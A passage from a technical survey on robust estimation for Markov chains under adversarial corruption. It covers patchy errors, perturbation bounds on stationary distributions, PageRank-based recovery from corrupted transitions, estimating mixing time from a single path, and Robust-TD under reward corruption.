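An innovation outlier does less harm than a corrupted reading when we estimate the factor 0.9. A jump to 100 followed by 90 and 81 shows the factor clearly, whereas an isolated 100 followed by an ordinary value pulls the estimate toward zero. Stockinger and Dutter report that the least-squares estimate of the factor remains consistent even when the shocks have infinite variance, and can then converge faster than it would with finite variance. These results do not extend to the least-squares estimate of the mean.

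Whether an innovation outlier counts as corruption depends on what the statistician wants to estimate. If large shocks are a normal part of the process, they give the readings heavy tails, which the median of means can handle as long as the readings have a suitable finite moment. If somebody caused the shocks and the target is the mean without them, they count as corruption in the form of forced transitions.

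False readings may also come in patches, for example when an instrument malfunctions for a while. Martin and Yohai (1986), in *Influence Functionals for Time Series*, cover both isolated errors and patches with one formula, in which a value from some other process replaces the true value whenever a switch is on. If independent coin flips set the switch, this is Huber contamination. If the switch tends to stay on once it is on, the errors form patches.

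### Why a patch can do less harm

In the median of means, one false reading can spoil a block as badly as a hundred can. With 10,000 readings in 56 blocks of 178, 100 false readings at random positions fall into about 47 different blocks. That is more than half the blocks, so the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong. If the 100 false readings are consecutive, they affect at most two blocks. In that case, for independent data and δ = 0.001, the ranking argument of de Juan and Mazuelas gives an error bound of 0.166σ, compared with 0.153σ for clean data and the same blocks.

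Whether false readings are scattered or clustered matters more for a Markov chain, because dependence requires long blocks. When 0.1% of the machine's readings were false and scattered, the median of consecutive block averages failed completely. Suppose instead that the false readings, 10,000 of ten million, come from five outages of 2,000 minutes each. With 160 blocks of 62,500 readings, the outages affect at most ten blocks, so the error is at most 0.11σ with probability at least 99%, the same bound as for ten isolated false readings.

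If the false readings come in patches of length L, there are εN/L patches, and each touches at most two blocks when L is no longer than a block. By the same argument as before, the corruption bias falls from order σ√(εv), where v is the variance inflation factor, to order σ√(εv/L). If a typical patch lasts about v steps, the bias is of order σ√ε, as with independent data.

Other methods don't benefit in this way. Interleaved blocks spread a patch over as many blocks as possible, and the trimmed mean doesn't depend on where the false readings fall within each half of the sample. Patches also make it harder to find outliers by deleting one observation at a time and refitting the model, since the rest of the patch still distorts the fit. Bruce and Martin, in *Leave-k-out Diagnostics for Time Series*, propose deleting k observations at a time for this reason. Stockinger and Dutter point out that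 the largest fraction of errors an estimator can withstand may differ between independent errors and patches, so a tolerance of 5%, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing how the errors arise.

### How far the stationary distribution can move

For forced transitions, the first thing to bound is the change in the stationary distribution. Much of the theory comes from people who simulate Markov chains, because they often replace the chain they want with a cheaper approximation. Rudolf, Smith and Quiroz (2024), in *Perturbations of Markov Chains*, give a basic bound with a short proof. They make two assumptions:

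1. One step of the original chain shrinks the distance between any two starting distributions to at most λ times what it was, for some λ below 1.
2. From every state, the next-step distributions of the original and the altered chain are at most ε apart.

Let D be the distance between the two stationary distributions. If both take a step of the original chain, they end up at most λD apart. Using the altered chain for one of them adds at most ε. But each stationary distribution stays the same under its own chain, so the distance after the step is still D. Hence D ≤ λD + ε, or

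D ≤ ε/(1 − λ).

For a chain with two states, the exact answer is easy to find. Suppose it moves from state 0 to state 1 with probability a and back with probability b, and the adversary raises a to a + ε. The stationary probability of state 1 rises from a/(a+b) to (a+ε)/(a+b+ε), an increase of

ε/(a+b+ε) · b/(a+b).

In total variation distance, λ is 1 − a − b if a + b is at most 1, so the general bound is ε/(a+b). For the machine with ε = 0.001, the formula gives an increase of 0.082, and the bound is 0.1. For the server that is busy a quarter of the time, the influence of past states fades much faster. Forcing the server into the busy state with probability 0.001 per minute raises the share of time it is busy by only 0.0019, and the bound is 0.0025.

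An adversary that chooses when to intervene can reach the bound. If it also prevents some repairs, so that a jammed machine recovers with probability 0.008 instead of 0.009, the share of jammed minutes rises by exactly 0.1, to 0.002/(0.002 + 0.008) = 0.2.

Some chains bring distributions closer only over several steps, and for these the same argument works with τ_mix steps at a time. By the definition of the mixing time, τ_mix steps at least halve the distance between two distributions, and the alterations over those steps add at most τ_mix·ε. So D ≤ D/2 + τ_mix·ε, which gives D ≤ 2ετ_mix. For the machine this bound is 0.256, which is looser than the previous one.

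If the readings have range R, the mean moves by at most R times D. Without a known range, total variation distance gives no bound on the mean, because even a rare state can have an enormous value. The theorem of Rudolf and colleagues also holds for distances that measure how far values move. Suppose the adversary adds at most 0.01 to each shock in the process with factor 0.9. If the distance between two values is the size of their difference, λ is 0.9, so the stationary mean moves by at most 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, and it moves by exactly that much if the adversary always adds 0.01.

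For some chains, the product of ε and the mixing time determines how far an alteration of size ε can move the stationary distribution. *Restart perturbations for reversible Markov chains* (Vial and Subramanian, 2019) studies chains with a cutoff, which stay far from π for a long time and then approach it abruptly, as some models of card shuffling do. It assumes that the chains are reversible and stay put with probability at least 1/2 at each step, and it considers the limit as the number of states grows. If ετ_mix tends to zero, the effect of any alteration of size ε on the stationary distribution vanishes. If ετ_mix tends to infinity, some alteration moves the stationary distribution as far as possible, to distance 1. If it tends to a constant c, the largest possible distance is 1 − e^(−c), which is about 0.63 for c = 1.

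The worst alteration restarts the chain from a badly chosen distribution with probability ε at each step. The chance of no restart in the last τ_mix steps is about e^(−c), where c = ετ_mix. If the chain has restarted in that time, it is still far from π. Vial and Subramanian suggest that chains that converge to π more abruptly are inherently less robust, because a chain that converges gradually has made some progress before the next restart.

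### When a few states are completely corrupt

All of these bounds assume that the transitions change only slightly at every state. *On Algorithmic Robustness of Corrupted Markov Chains* (Gaitonde and Mossel, 2025) instead lets the adversary completely rewrite the transitions out of some states, as long as those states have total probability at most ε/2 under the original chain's stationary distribution π. It also allows small changes at every state, weighted by π. The algorithm receives the corrupted transition matrix and must recover the original π.

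The stationary distribution of the corrupted matrix can be very different from that of the original. For example, a visitor to a set of 10,000 web pages might stay on the current page with probability 0.75 and otherwise jump to a page chosen uniformly at random. Each page then has stationary probability 0.0001. If the owner of one page rewrites its links so that they all lead back to it, the visitor eventually arrives there and never leaves, so that page's stationary probability becomes 1.

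The remedy is PageRank, which Brin and Page introduced for ranking web pages. At each step, with probability r, the chain restarts from a state drawn from a chosen distribution. With r = 0.005 and restarts at a uniformly random page, the trap's share in the example falls from 100% to about 0.5%, because a visitor who falls into it escapes after 200 steps on average.

Gaitonde and Mossel prove a general version. Let γ be the spectral gap of the original chain, and suppose that its states have roughly equal stationary probabilities. If the adversary rewrites a fraction ε of the rows, PageRank with uniform restarts recovers π to within order √(ε/γ) in total variation distance, up to logarithmic factors. The proof balances two errors. Restarting with probability r at each step moves the clean chain's stationary distribution by about r/γ, while the corrupt states add about ε/r, because the chain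 has only about 1/r steps to reach them before it restarts. These errors are equal when r = √(εγ). With ε = 0.0001 and γ = 0.25, this gives r = 0.005 and an error of about 0.02 from each source, ignoring constants and logarithms.

When the stationary probabilities differ a lot, the restart distribution must not heavily overweight states that are rare under π. Gaitonde and Mossel suggest using a stationary distribution computed before the attack, which is realistic for a network that somebody analyzes regularly.

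They also describe cases in which no algorithm can succeed:

- It is not enough to limit the number of corrupt states. In a star-shaped network, the center has stationary probability 1/2, and the many outer nodes share the rest equally. By rewriting the transitions out of the center, an adversary can give one outer node a probability of 1/4. The result looks like an equally legitimate chain with similar mixing. The two stationary distributions are about 1/4 apart, so any estimate is at least about 1/8 away from one of them.
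- If ε is as large as γ, recovery can be impossible even when the transitions change only slightly at each state. For some chains, the unavoidable error is of order ε/γ.

PageRank achieves an error of order √(ε/γ), while the lower bound is of order ε/γ. Gaitonde and Mossel leave open whether a better algorithm could close this gap.

This result requires a transition matrix for the whole chain, so it does not solve estimating a mean from one path. If the visitor has already entered the trap, the rest of the recorded path repeats one page, and the statistician can't learn anything about pages the visitor never reached.

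### An adversary who knows only the past

*Learning Gaussian Graphical Models from a Glauber Trajectory Without Mixing* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a corruption model between Huber and strong contamination. Each sample is corrupted at random with probability η. An adversary chooses the false values based on everything that has happened so far, but without knowing the future.

The model comes from a problem that has no real adversary. Shen and colleagues want to learn which of n jointly normal variables directly influence one another, when each is directly linked to at most d others. The data are one run of Glauber dynamics, a Markov chain that repeatedly picks a variable at random and redraws it from its distribution given all the others. This chain can take arbitrarily long to mix, so thinning the run until the samples are nearly independent may be impossible.

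The method looks at short windows of time instead. Suppose a variable updates twice in a window and none of its neighbors updates in between. Both new values then have the same mean, so their difference contains only fresh noise, whatever state the chain was in. Since the neighbors are unknown, the statistician can't tell which windows meet this condition. The proof therefore treats the windows that don't as corrupt samples, whose values may depend on the past in any way.

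Shen and colleagues combine such samples by taking their median. They assume that, whatever has happened so far, the next sample is corrupt with probability at most η, and that otherwise it is centered at μ with tails no heavier than those of a standard normal distribution. If η is at most 0.1 and there are at least 2 log(2/δ)/η² samples, the median is within 5η of μ with probability at least 1−δ.

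1. Flag a sample if it is corrupt or if it exceeds μ + 5η. The median can exceed μ + 5η only if at least half of the samples have a flag.
2. Given the past, the next sample gets a flag with probability less than 1/2 − η/2. For η = 0.01, this probability is at most 0.490.
3. After each sample, subtract the probability of a flag given the past from the number of flags, which is 0 or 1, and keep a running total. The expected change in this total is always zero, which makes it a martingale.
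4. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far a martingale with bounded steps can drift. The probability that half of the samples have flags is at most e^(−nη²/2) for n samples. The same argument covers errors in the other direction.

For η = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the stated condition requires about 152,000 samples, but using the exact probability in step 2 reduces this to about 38,500. The samples need not be independent, because the proof uses only the probability of a flag given the past. Shen and colleagues note that the lemma does not cover an adversary who knows the whole trajectory. Such an adversary could choose false values that reveal future noise, so later clean samples would no longer be centered at μ given the record so far.

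Samples must be chosen carefully if they are to be centered given the past. Comparing variable i's updates before and after an update of variable j, to measure how j affects i, does not give such samples, because the noise in the first update of i also influences j. Shen and colleagues found that earlier work by Tirukkonda, Rayas and Dasarathy had overlooked this. An extra update of i at the start of the window removes the dependence. The resulting algorithm does not depend on the mixing time, but its proven run length is about 3 × 10¹⁴ · d³ log(4n/δ)/s⁵ units of time, where s is the strength of the weakest connection and each variable updates about once per unit. Shen and colleagues say the constants rule out practical use.

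The readings of an ordinary Markov chain are not centered at μ given the past, since a jammed machine is very likely to still be jammed a minute later. But the averages of long blocks are nearly centered at μ if there are gaps between the blocks. For the machine, if each block has 28,700 readings and the 460 readings after it are skipped, the next block starts from a distribution within 0.009 of π, whatever happened earlier. Its average therefore differs from μ by more than 0.05 with probability at most 0.259. The martingale argument then requires 40 blocks for δ = 0.01, or about 1.2 million readings, compared with 2.5 million for the coupling of odd and even blocks.

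When independent coin flips decide which readings are corrupted, the corruption only adds the probability that a block contains a false reading. If one reading in a million is false, 51 blocks are enough, even if the false values depend on the past.

### Which cases the mean-estimation theorems cover

The theorems for dependent data in the earlier sections cover false readings, but they differ in who may choose the positions.

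| What the adversary changes | Is the path still clean? | Guarantee for the original mean |
|---|---|---|
| Readings, by independent coin flips | Yes | Maity and Mitra, with thinning |
| Readings at positions it chooses, including patches | Yes | Lovas and Tukora, if it alters few enough blocks |
| Reports of the state | Yes | As for readings, if the target is the mean of a function of the state |
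| Transitions | No | None |

The 2025 theorem of Maity and Mitra doesn't cover corruption that comes in patches, because it requires independent coin flips to decide which readings are corrupted. The bound of Lovas and Tukora can improve when corruption is patchy. False state reports are harmless when estimating the mean of bounded values, but they cause more trouble when an algorithm uses the reported state to decide what to do with a reading. Maity and Mitra's 2026 work on Q-learning with independent states allows false reports of the next state.

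If the adversary alters transitions according to a fixed rule, the theorems still apply to the altered chain, as long as it mixes. The estimate approaches the altered chain's mean, which is within Rε/(1−λ) of the original mean for readings with range R. Each step of the altered chain multiplies distances by at most λ + 2ε, so it mixes almost as fast as the original if ε is much smaller than 1−λ. For the machine, 1−λ is 0.01, so both bounds are useless even if the adversary interferes in only 1% of the minutes.

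## What if the mixing time, the variance and the corruption fraction are unknown?

In the theorems so far, the block counts, cutoffs and thinning gaps depend on quantities that the statistician may not know. The table lists what must be known to compute each estimator.

| Estimator | Failure probability δ | Corruption fraction ε | Standard deviation σ | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of means | Yes | If the data are corrupted | No | Assumes none |
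| Trimmed mean | Yes | Yes | No | Assumes none |
| Catoni's estimator | Yes | If the data are corrupted | Yes | Assumes none |
| Lee–Valiant estimator | Yes | Covers clean data only | No | Assumes none |
| RUMEM (thinned median of means) | Yes | Yes | No | Mixing time |
| Median of consecutive blocks | Yes | If the data are corrupted | A bound on a moment | Mixing coefficients |

The last row follows Lovas and Tukora.

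A "no" under σ means only that computing the estimate does not require σ. The error bound is still a multiple of σ, and σ cannot always be estimated from the data. Suppose X equals c with probability 0.00001 and 0 otherwise. The true mean is c/100,000, but a sample of 10,000 is all zeros with probability 0.90, whatever c is. No finite error bar computed from those zeros can cover the true mean for every c.

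### One estimate for every failure probability

Unlike σ, δ is known, because the statistician chooses it. But Lugosi and Mendelson consider it undesirable for the estimate to depend on δ. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015) proves that no single estimator can have the sub-Gaussian error rate for all δ at once if the statistician knows only that the variance is finite.

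An example with zeros and ones shows the difficulty. Suppose a sample of 10,000 contains ten ones. If the probability p of a one is 0.001, this is the expected number. If p is 0.00001, the expected number is 0.1, and ten or more ones occur with probability about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Now require an error of at most σ√(2(1 + log(1/δ))/N) for every δ, and multiply the estimate by N so that it counts ones:

- For p = 0.001 and δ = 0.5, the estimated count must be within 5.8 of 10, so at least 4.2.
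- For p = 0.00001 and δ = 10⁻¹⁷, it must be within 2.8 of 0.1, so at most 2.9.

No single answer for samples with ten ones satisfies both. Allowing a constant larger than √2 doesn't help, because one can then choose two values of p that are further apart.

An estimator that takes δ as an input can give different answers for different values of δ. At δ = 0.5, the standard median of means uses 6 blocks and returns a count near ten. At δ = 10⁻¹⁷, it uses 314 blocks, of which at most ten contain a one, so it returns 0. Lee and Valiant accept that their estimator must take δ as an input for the same reason.

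The two cases conflict because σ is ten times larger in one than in the other. For a statistician who knows σ to within a factor R, Devroye and colleagues construct a single estimator that works for all δ down to order e^(−N/2), with a constant of about 24R. Symmetry or a bound on the kurtosis can replace this knowledge, but for a smaller range of δ. With finite variance alone, a single estimator is still possible if we accept an error that grows like log(1/δ) instead of its square root, an option Devroye and colleagues credit to Catoni. At δ = 10⁻⁶, this factor is 13.8 instead of 3.7.

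### Searching for the variance

When the upper bound on σ is far too high, the guarantee for Catoni's estimator is far too wide. If the statistician knows only that σ lies between 0.01 and 10,000, for example, Lepski's method can search over candidate values in that range instead of relying on the upper bound.

1. List candidates from 0.01 to 10,000, each 10% larger than the one before. This takes 146 values.
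2. For each candidate, compute Catoni's estimate with failure probability δ/146, and form the interval that should contain μ if σ is no larger than the candidate.
3. Start with the largest candidate's interval and intersect it with the next smaller one, and so on. Stop just before the intersection would become empty, and report its midpoint.

With probability at least 1−δ, every candidate at or above the true σ gives an interval that contains μ. These intervals all overlap, so the procedure gets at least as far as the narrowest of them. It may continue to candidates below σ, whose intervals can miss μ, but the final answer stays inside the narrowest interval from the candidates at or above σ. That interval also contains μ, so the error is at most its length.

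For N = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, that length is at most 0.11σ, compared with an error bound of 0.039σ when σ is known. The median of means guarantees 0.150σ without a search. If each candidate is twice the previous one, the search guarantees only 0.18σ, so a coarse search gives a worse guarantee than switching to the median of means.

Devroye and colleagues apply the same construction to the failure probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which turns a family of confidence intervals into one estimator that works for every δ. No such estimator exists under finite variance alone, so no procedure can compute confidence intervals of sub-Gaussian length from the data alone. After the search, the statistician knows that the error is probably below 0.11σ but still doesn't know σ.

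### Searching for the corruption fraction

Guessing ε too low can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. This can happen, for example, when 1% of the values are false and enormous but a trimmed mean clips only 0.5% at each end. Guessing too high does much less harm, because the error bound for finite variance grows like √ε, so a guess four times the true fraction doubles the bound.

Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, show how to do without that upper bound. Their general technique converts any robust estimator that needs a tight bound on ε into one that needs no bound and is essentially as accurate. They derive it by reducing the task to a geometric puzzle.

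For a single mean with known σ, intersecting intervals is enough. The median of means with 10,000 independent observations and δ = 0.001 had error bounds of 0.48σ, 0.98σ and 1.35σ for corruption fractions of 1%, 5% and 10%. If the true fraction is 1%, the intervals for these three fractions all contain μ with probability at least 0.997. The search then gives an answer inside the 1% interval, so its error is at most 0.96σ. This is twice the bound when ε is known, but better than the 1.35σ from assuming 10%. If a safe upper bound on ε is within a factor of four of the truth, the search is no better than using that upper bound.

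The search needs σ to set the widths of the intervals, and every other method also needs some such knowledge. Suppose 99% of the observations are 0 and 1% are 10. The data may be clean, with mean 0.1 and σ about 1, or the clean data may be all zeros, with mean 0 and σ = 0, and an adversary may have added the tens. With unlimited data, an estimator that adapted to both σ and ε would have to answer 0.1 in the first case and 0 in the second, although the data look the same. If the statistician knows that σ is about 1, an answer of 0.1 is acceptable in either case, because an error of order σ√ε is unavoidable.

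### Estimating the mixing time from one path

For dependent data, the statistician also needs to know how quickly the chain mixes. Lovas and Tukora note that in practice people rely on decay rates proved for specific models, such as autoregressions. If the chain has finitely many states and the statistician can observe them, they can instead estimate the mixing time from the path. *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015) gave the first procedure that computes a confidence interval for the mixing time of a reversible chain from one path, without requiring any parameters of the chain as input.

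The basic way to estimate the spectral gap is to count how often each state follows each other state, form a matrix from these counts, and compute its eigenvalues. This works badly for slow chains. The machine that is jammed a tenth of the time has a second eigenvalue of 0.99, so its spectral gap is 0.01. If the estimated eigenvalue is off by up to 0.01, the estimated gap can be anything from 0 to 0.02.

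Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path*, improve the estimate by using every a-th state. They double a until the chain formed by these states has an estimated gap above 0.31, then convert the result back to single steps. For the machine, this should happen at a = 64, where the eigenvalue is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 0.53. If the estimate of that eigenvalue is off by 0.05, the estimate of the machine's gap is still between 0.0086 and 0.0115.

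A confidence interval is harder to obtain, because the accuracy of these estimates depends on the unknown gap and on the probability of the rarest state. Hsu and colleagues avoid this problem by using the Markov property. Whenever the chain is in state x, its next state is a fresh draw from row x of the transition matrix. The accuracy of the estimated row therefore depends only on the number of visits to x, which the statistician can count. Hsu and colleagues then calculate the stationary distribution and the gap from the estimated matrix, and track how errors in its entries affect both. The interval's width shrinks roughly as 1/√N.

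*Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) extended the approach to non-reversible chains by estimating Paulin's pseudo spectral gap, γ_ps. *Improved Estimation of Relaxation Time in Non-reversible Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2022) then reduced the required path length to the form it has for reversible chains.

Both kinds of gap determine the mixing time only up to a factor that depends on the probability of the rarest state. *Mixing Time Estimation in Ergodic Markov Chains from a Single Trajectory* (Wolfer, 2019) avoids this factor by comparing the distributions that the chain reaches after s steps from different starting states. This estimates the mixing time to within a factor of 3.

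The next table gives the path lengths these methods need to get within a constant factor of the true value, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of states, γ* is the absolute spectral gap, and π_min is the smallest stationary probability.

| Method | Chains covered | Path length | For the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, without skipping | Reversible | 1/(π_min γ*³) | 10,000,000 |
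| Hsu and colleagues, with skipping | Reversible | 1/(π_min γ*) | 1,000 |
| Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2022 | All finite ergodic | 1/(π_min γ_ps) | 500 |
| Wolfer, mixing time itself | All finite ergodic | dτ_mix²/π_min | 330,000 |

The smaller numbers are not realistic sample sizes, since the machine jams only about once in 1,000 minutes. A run of 111,000 minutes contains about 100 jams and 100 repairs, enough to estimate both rates to within roughly 10%. With a reliable log of the states, finding the mixing time therefore takes far less data than RUMEM's theorem required for the same machine, which was about 33 million readings.

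### A path that never left one region

Hsu and colleagues also prove that the path length must be at least of order 1/π_min. They compare two chains that move from a common state to a rare one with the same small probability. One returns almost at once, while the other stays in the rare state for two steps on average. Their spectral gaps are 1 and slightly above 1/2, but a path that never reaches the rare state is equally likely under both chains.

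A record can miss a whole region of the chain's states in the same way. Suppose the server that averages 40 milliseconds has a second mode in which every response takes ten times as long, and it switches between modes with probability 10⁻⁸ per minute. The long-run mean is 220 milliseconds, and the mixing time is about 35 million minutes. A run of ten million minutes that starts in the ordinary mode stays there with probability 0.90. The record then looks exactly like one from a server with no second mode, a mean of 40 milliseconds and a mixing time of 3 minutes, so no calculation on the record can tell the two servers apart.

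The confidence intervals of Hsu and colleagues remain valid here only because their procedure starts from a complete list of states. If the list includes states the path never visited, the interval is too wide to be useful. A statistician who doesn't know about the slow mode would leave its states off the list and get a narrow interval around the wrong value.

This obstacle also limits more general methods. Khaleghi and Lugosi (2021), in *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process*, assume only that the process is stationary and ergodic, which means that long-run frequencies along a single path match the true probabilities. The process need not be a Markov chain. From one path, they estimate the sums of the α-mixing and β-mixing coefficients. Each estimate converges to the true sum, or grows without limit if that sum is infinite. Yao (2026), in *Strongly Consistent Estimation of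 the Extended ℓ1-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients*, proved the same for φ-mixing, which Khaleghi and Lugosi had left open.

These sums bound the variance inflation factor v for bounded readings. If readings lie between 0 and 1, two readings k steps apart have covariance at most α(k). For the machine, the coefficients from k = 1 onward add up to 8.91 and σ² is 0.09, so v is at most 1 + 2 × 8.91/0.09 = 199, which is also its exact value.

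But convergence in the limit gives no error bound at a given N. Grünewälder and Khaleghi (2024), in *Estimating the Mixing Coefficients of Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes*, explain that no rate of convergence can hold for all stationary ergodic processes. For Markov chains whose β coefficients fall exponentially, they obtain rates, which are about log(N)/√N if the number of states is finite. Their method requires a known bound on how slowly the coefficients fall. The bound can be loose, since it affects only the constant, but it can't come from the path itself.

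### Adapting without an estimate

Intersecting intervals also works when the mixing time is unknown. RUMEM's guarantee remains valid when the supplied value exceeds the true τ_mix, so one can run it with τ = 1, 2, 4 and so on, then combine the intervals as before. The error is at most a small multiple of the bound for the true mixing time, apart from a slightly larger logarithm. Computing the interval widths requires ε and bounds on the readings, and the largest candidate must be at least τ_mix. For the server with a slow mode, that candidate would have to be about 35 million minutes, which is longer than the record.

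Dorfman and Levy, whose coupling argument RUMEM's proof adapts, found a way to optimize without knowing the mixing time. Their 2022 method estimates an average slope at each step. It picks a random batch length, choosing 2^J with probability 2^(−J). It then takes one measured slope and adds 2^J times the difference between the average over the batch and the average over its first half. This estimate has the same expected value as an average over the longest permitted batch, although most batches are short. The step size adjusts to the slopes seen so far, which removes the remaining need for τ_mix.

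This method fails under corruption, because a single false slope can move an ordinary average arbitrarily far. Robust averages would not fix it. The method multiplies the difference between two averages by 2^J. On clean data, that difference shrinks as batches grow, which offsets the factor, but under corruption it can remain of order σ√ε. With ε = 1%, a batch of 1,024 could produce an error of order 100σ. Robust averages would also need a gap or block length suited to the mixing time, a requirement the method was meant to avoid.

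### When the mixing estimate is itself corrupted

The effect of corruption on the mixing estimate depends on whether the statistician sees the true states. In the reinforcement learning model of Maity and Mitra, the adversary falsifies rewards but the learner sees the true states, so the transition counts are clean and the methods above work as usual. They no longer do if the log of states is wrong. In the earlier example, a few false reports of a jam halved the machine's apparent mixing time.

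RUMEM also applies when the statistician sees only the corrupted readings. Noisy readings generally do not form a Markov chain, so counting transitions between them cannot replace counting transitions between states. The natural alternative, measuring the correlation between readings, is very sensitive to corruption. If 0.1% of the machine's readings are replaced at random by 1,000, the variance of the readings rises from 0.09 to about 1,000. The correlation between neighboring readings falls from 0.99 to below 0.0001, so a strongly dependent series looks independent.

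Clipping the readings to the range from 0 to 1 removes most of the damage. The correlation is then 0.980 between readings one step apart and 0.970 between readings two steps apart. Estimating the spectral gap from the first correlation alone gives 0.02, twice the true value. The ratio of the second correlation to the first is 0.99, which gives the correct gap of 0.01, because random corruption by a fixed value reduces the correlations at all distances by the same factor.

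A strong adversary can hide slow mixing. If the server spent 5,000 of ten million minutes in its slow mode, an adversary allowed 10,000 changes could replace all of those readings with ordinary ones. Underestimating the mixing time is more dangerous than overestimating it, which mainly wastes data.

### Checking for stability

A user can repeat the analysis with different gaps and block lengths to see whether the answer changes. If it does, at least one setting is wrong, but all of them may be wrong even if the answer stays the same. On clean data from the machine, the median of consecutive block averages is 0 for every block length up to 588, so someone who tried lengths from 10 to 500 would get the same wrong answer each time.

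Corruption can prevent the median from settling at the correct answer over any range of block lengths. Suppose 0.1% of the readings, at random positions, are enormous. With ample data, the median is 0 for blocks of up to about 290 readings, and it is enormous for blocks longer than about 690, because most of those contain a false reading. Between those lengths, it climbs from 0 to enormous values without settling at 0.1.

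Varying the thinning gap is more informative in this case. With blocks of 90 retained readings, the estimate is 0 if the gap is one step, but close to 0.1 for gaps above about 500. Comparing estimators that fail for different reasons also helps. The trimmed mean with 1% clipped at each end gives about 0.1 here, which is a reason to doubt a median of 0.

None of these checks would reveal the server's slow mode, because every gap, block length and estimator would give 40 milliseconds. Hsu and colleagues note that mixing is much easier to test if one can restart the chain from any chosen state. Even a few short runs started in the slow mode would expose the problem here. With only one recorded path, an upper limit on the mixing time has to come from knowledge of how the server works.

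## What do these estimators achieve in reinforcement learning with corrupted rewards?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing the action in each state. The value V(s) of a state s is the expected sum of future rewards from s under the policy, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

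Suppose the machine that is jammed a tenth of the time earns 1 for each minute it works and nothing while jammed, and let the discount factor γ be 0.9. The working state then has value 9.92 and the jammed state 0.74. The gap is wide because a jam lasts 111 minutes on average, while γ puts most of the weight on the next twenty minutes.

Estimating V for a fixed policy is called policy evaluation. TD(0), a temporal-difference method that Richard Sutton published in 1988, does this without using the transition probabilities. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, it adds α(r + γV(s′) − V(s)) to its estimate of V(s), where α is a small step size. To find the best policy, Q-learning estimates Q*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and the best actions afterward. It moves its estimate toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′. Each step starts in the state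 where the last one ended, so both algorithms normally learn from a single path of a Markov chain.

### How false rewards redirect TD(0)

When there are too many states for a table, TD(0) approximates each value by a weighted sum of d features of the state. On clean data, the weights converge to a limit w*. In 2025 Maity and Mitra worked out what happens if the learner receives a false reward C(s) with probability ε whenever it is in state s, and the true mean reward otherwise. With step sizes that shrink at the usual rate, the weights converge with probability 1 to

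(1−ε)w* + εw_C, where w_C = −A⁻¹ΦᵀDC.

Here Φ is the feature matrix, with one row per state, D is the diagonal matrix of stationary probabilities, and A = ΦᵀD(γP − I)Φ, where P is the transition matrix. The vector w_C is the limit that TD(0) would reach if every reward were false. The adversary can choose any target, solve this equation for C, and make TD(0) converge to that target. If ε is smaller, the adversary can still do this by using larger false rewards.

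For example, an adversary with ε = 0.001 can make TD(0) swap the values of the machine's two states. The adversary reports a reward of −933 in one of every thousand working minutes and +1,066 in one of every thousand jammed minutes. TD(0) then converges to 0.74 for a working machine and 9.92 for a jammed one. In the long run TD(0) responds only to the average reward in each state, so a small fraction of extreme rewards can distort its values just as they distort a sample mean.

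### Robust-TD

The reward enters the TD(0) update only through the product of the reward and the current state's features. The rest of the update depends on the states, which this adversary cannot corrupt. Maity and Mitra's algorithm, Robust-TD, therefore leaves that part unchanged and replaces the product with a robust estimate of its long-run mean. For each feature, it applies RUMEM, the thinned median of means, to all past values of the product. A robust average of the rewards alone would not work, because the update depends on which features go with which rewards.

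RUMEM's guarantee can fail, and even rare failures can add a lot to the mean squared error, which the theorem bounds. For example, an error of a million that occurs with probability 10⁻⁹ would add 1,000. Robust-TD therefore sets the whole estimate to zero if its length exceeds a threshold, the largest possible length of the true mean plus RUMEM's error bound. This limits the error when the guarantee fails. It doesn't change the estimate when the guarantee holds, because the estimate's length is then below the threshold.

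After N steps, and ignoring logarithms, the mean squared distance between the weights and w* is at most of order

G · (τσ²/N + εσ₁²), where G = d/(ω²(1−γ)²).

In this bound, τ measures the mixing time. The quantity σ₁ is the maximum of 1, the bound on the mean rewards, and the standard deviation ρ of the reward noise, while σ also accounts for the size of w* and the starting weights. The number ω is the smallest eigenvalue of ΦᵀDΦ, which equals the smallest stationary probability when there is one feature per state. When ε = 0, the bound matches earlier results for TD(0) up to logarithmic factors.

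The factor G appears because TD(0) pulls the weights toward w* with a strength of at least ω(1−γ). A constant error in the reward term pushes them away, and the weights settle where the two balance. The resulting error in the weights can be as large as the error in the reward term divided by ω(1−γ), and squaring this gives the denominator of G.

This can matter for rare states. Suppose there is one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. For ε = 0.001, RUMEM's blocks contain at most 83 retained readings. If a state has a stationary probability below about 0.8%, most blocks contain no visit to it, so the median is 0 and Robust-TD sets its reward to zero, whatever its true value. The error in that state's reward is then 100%, even though the error in the long-run mean of the product is small, as RUMEM's theorem guarantees.

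The constants are again large. With ten features and ε = 0.001, RUMEM's sample-size condition first holds after about 1.8 million steps, even if the chain mixes in a single step.

### Why O(ε) and √ε agree

Maity and Mitra also proved that for any estimator, there is a reward process for which the error in the value function is at least of order ρ√ε/(1−γ) with probability at least 1/2. The process needs only one state, whose value is the mean reward divided by 1−γ, so the lower bound for mean estimation under Huber contamination applies after dividing by 1−γ. The rare rewards in this construction are ρ/√ε or −ρ/√ε.

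The upper bound contains ε and the lower bound contains √ε because the upper bound is on the squared error. Reducing corruption from 1% to 0.25% divides the corruption term in the squared error by four and halves the error itself. The two bounds depend on ε and γ in the same way, but only the upper bound contains 1/ω² and the mixing time. When the rewards have no noise, the lower bound is zero, but the upper bound keeps its corruption term because Robust-TD pools rewards from states with different means.

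### Q-learning with a simulator

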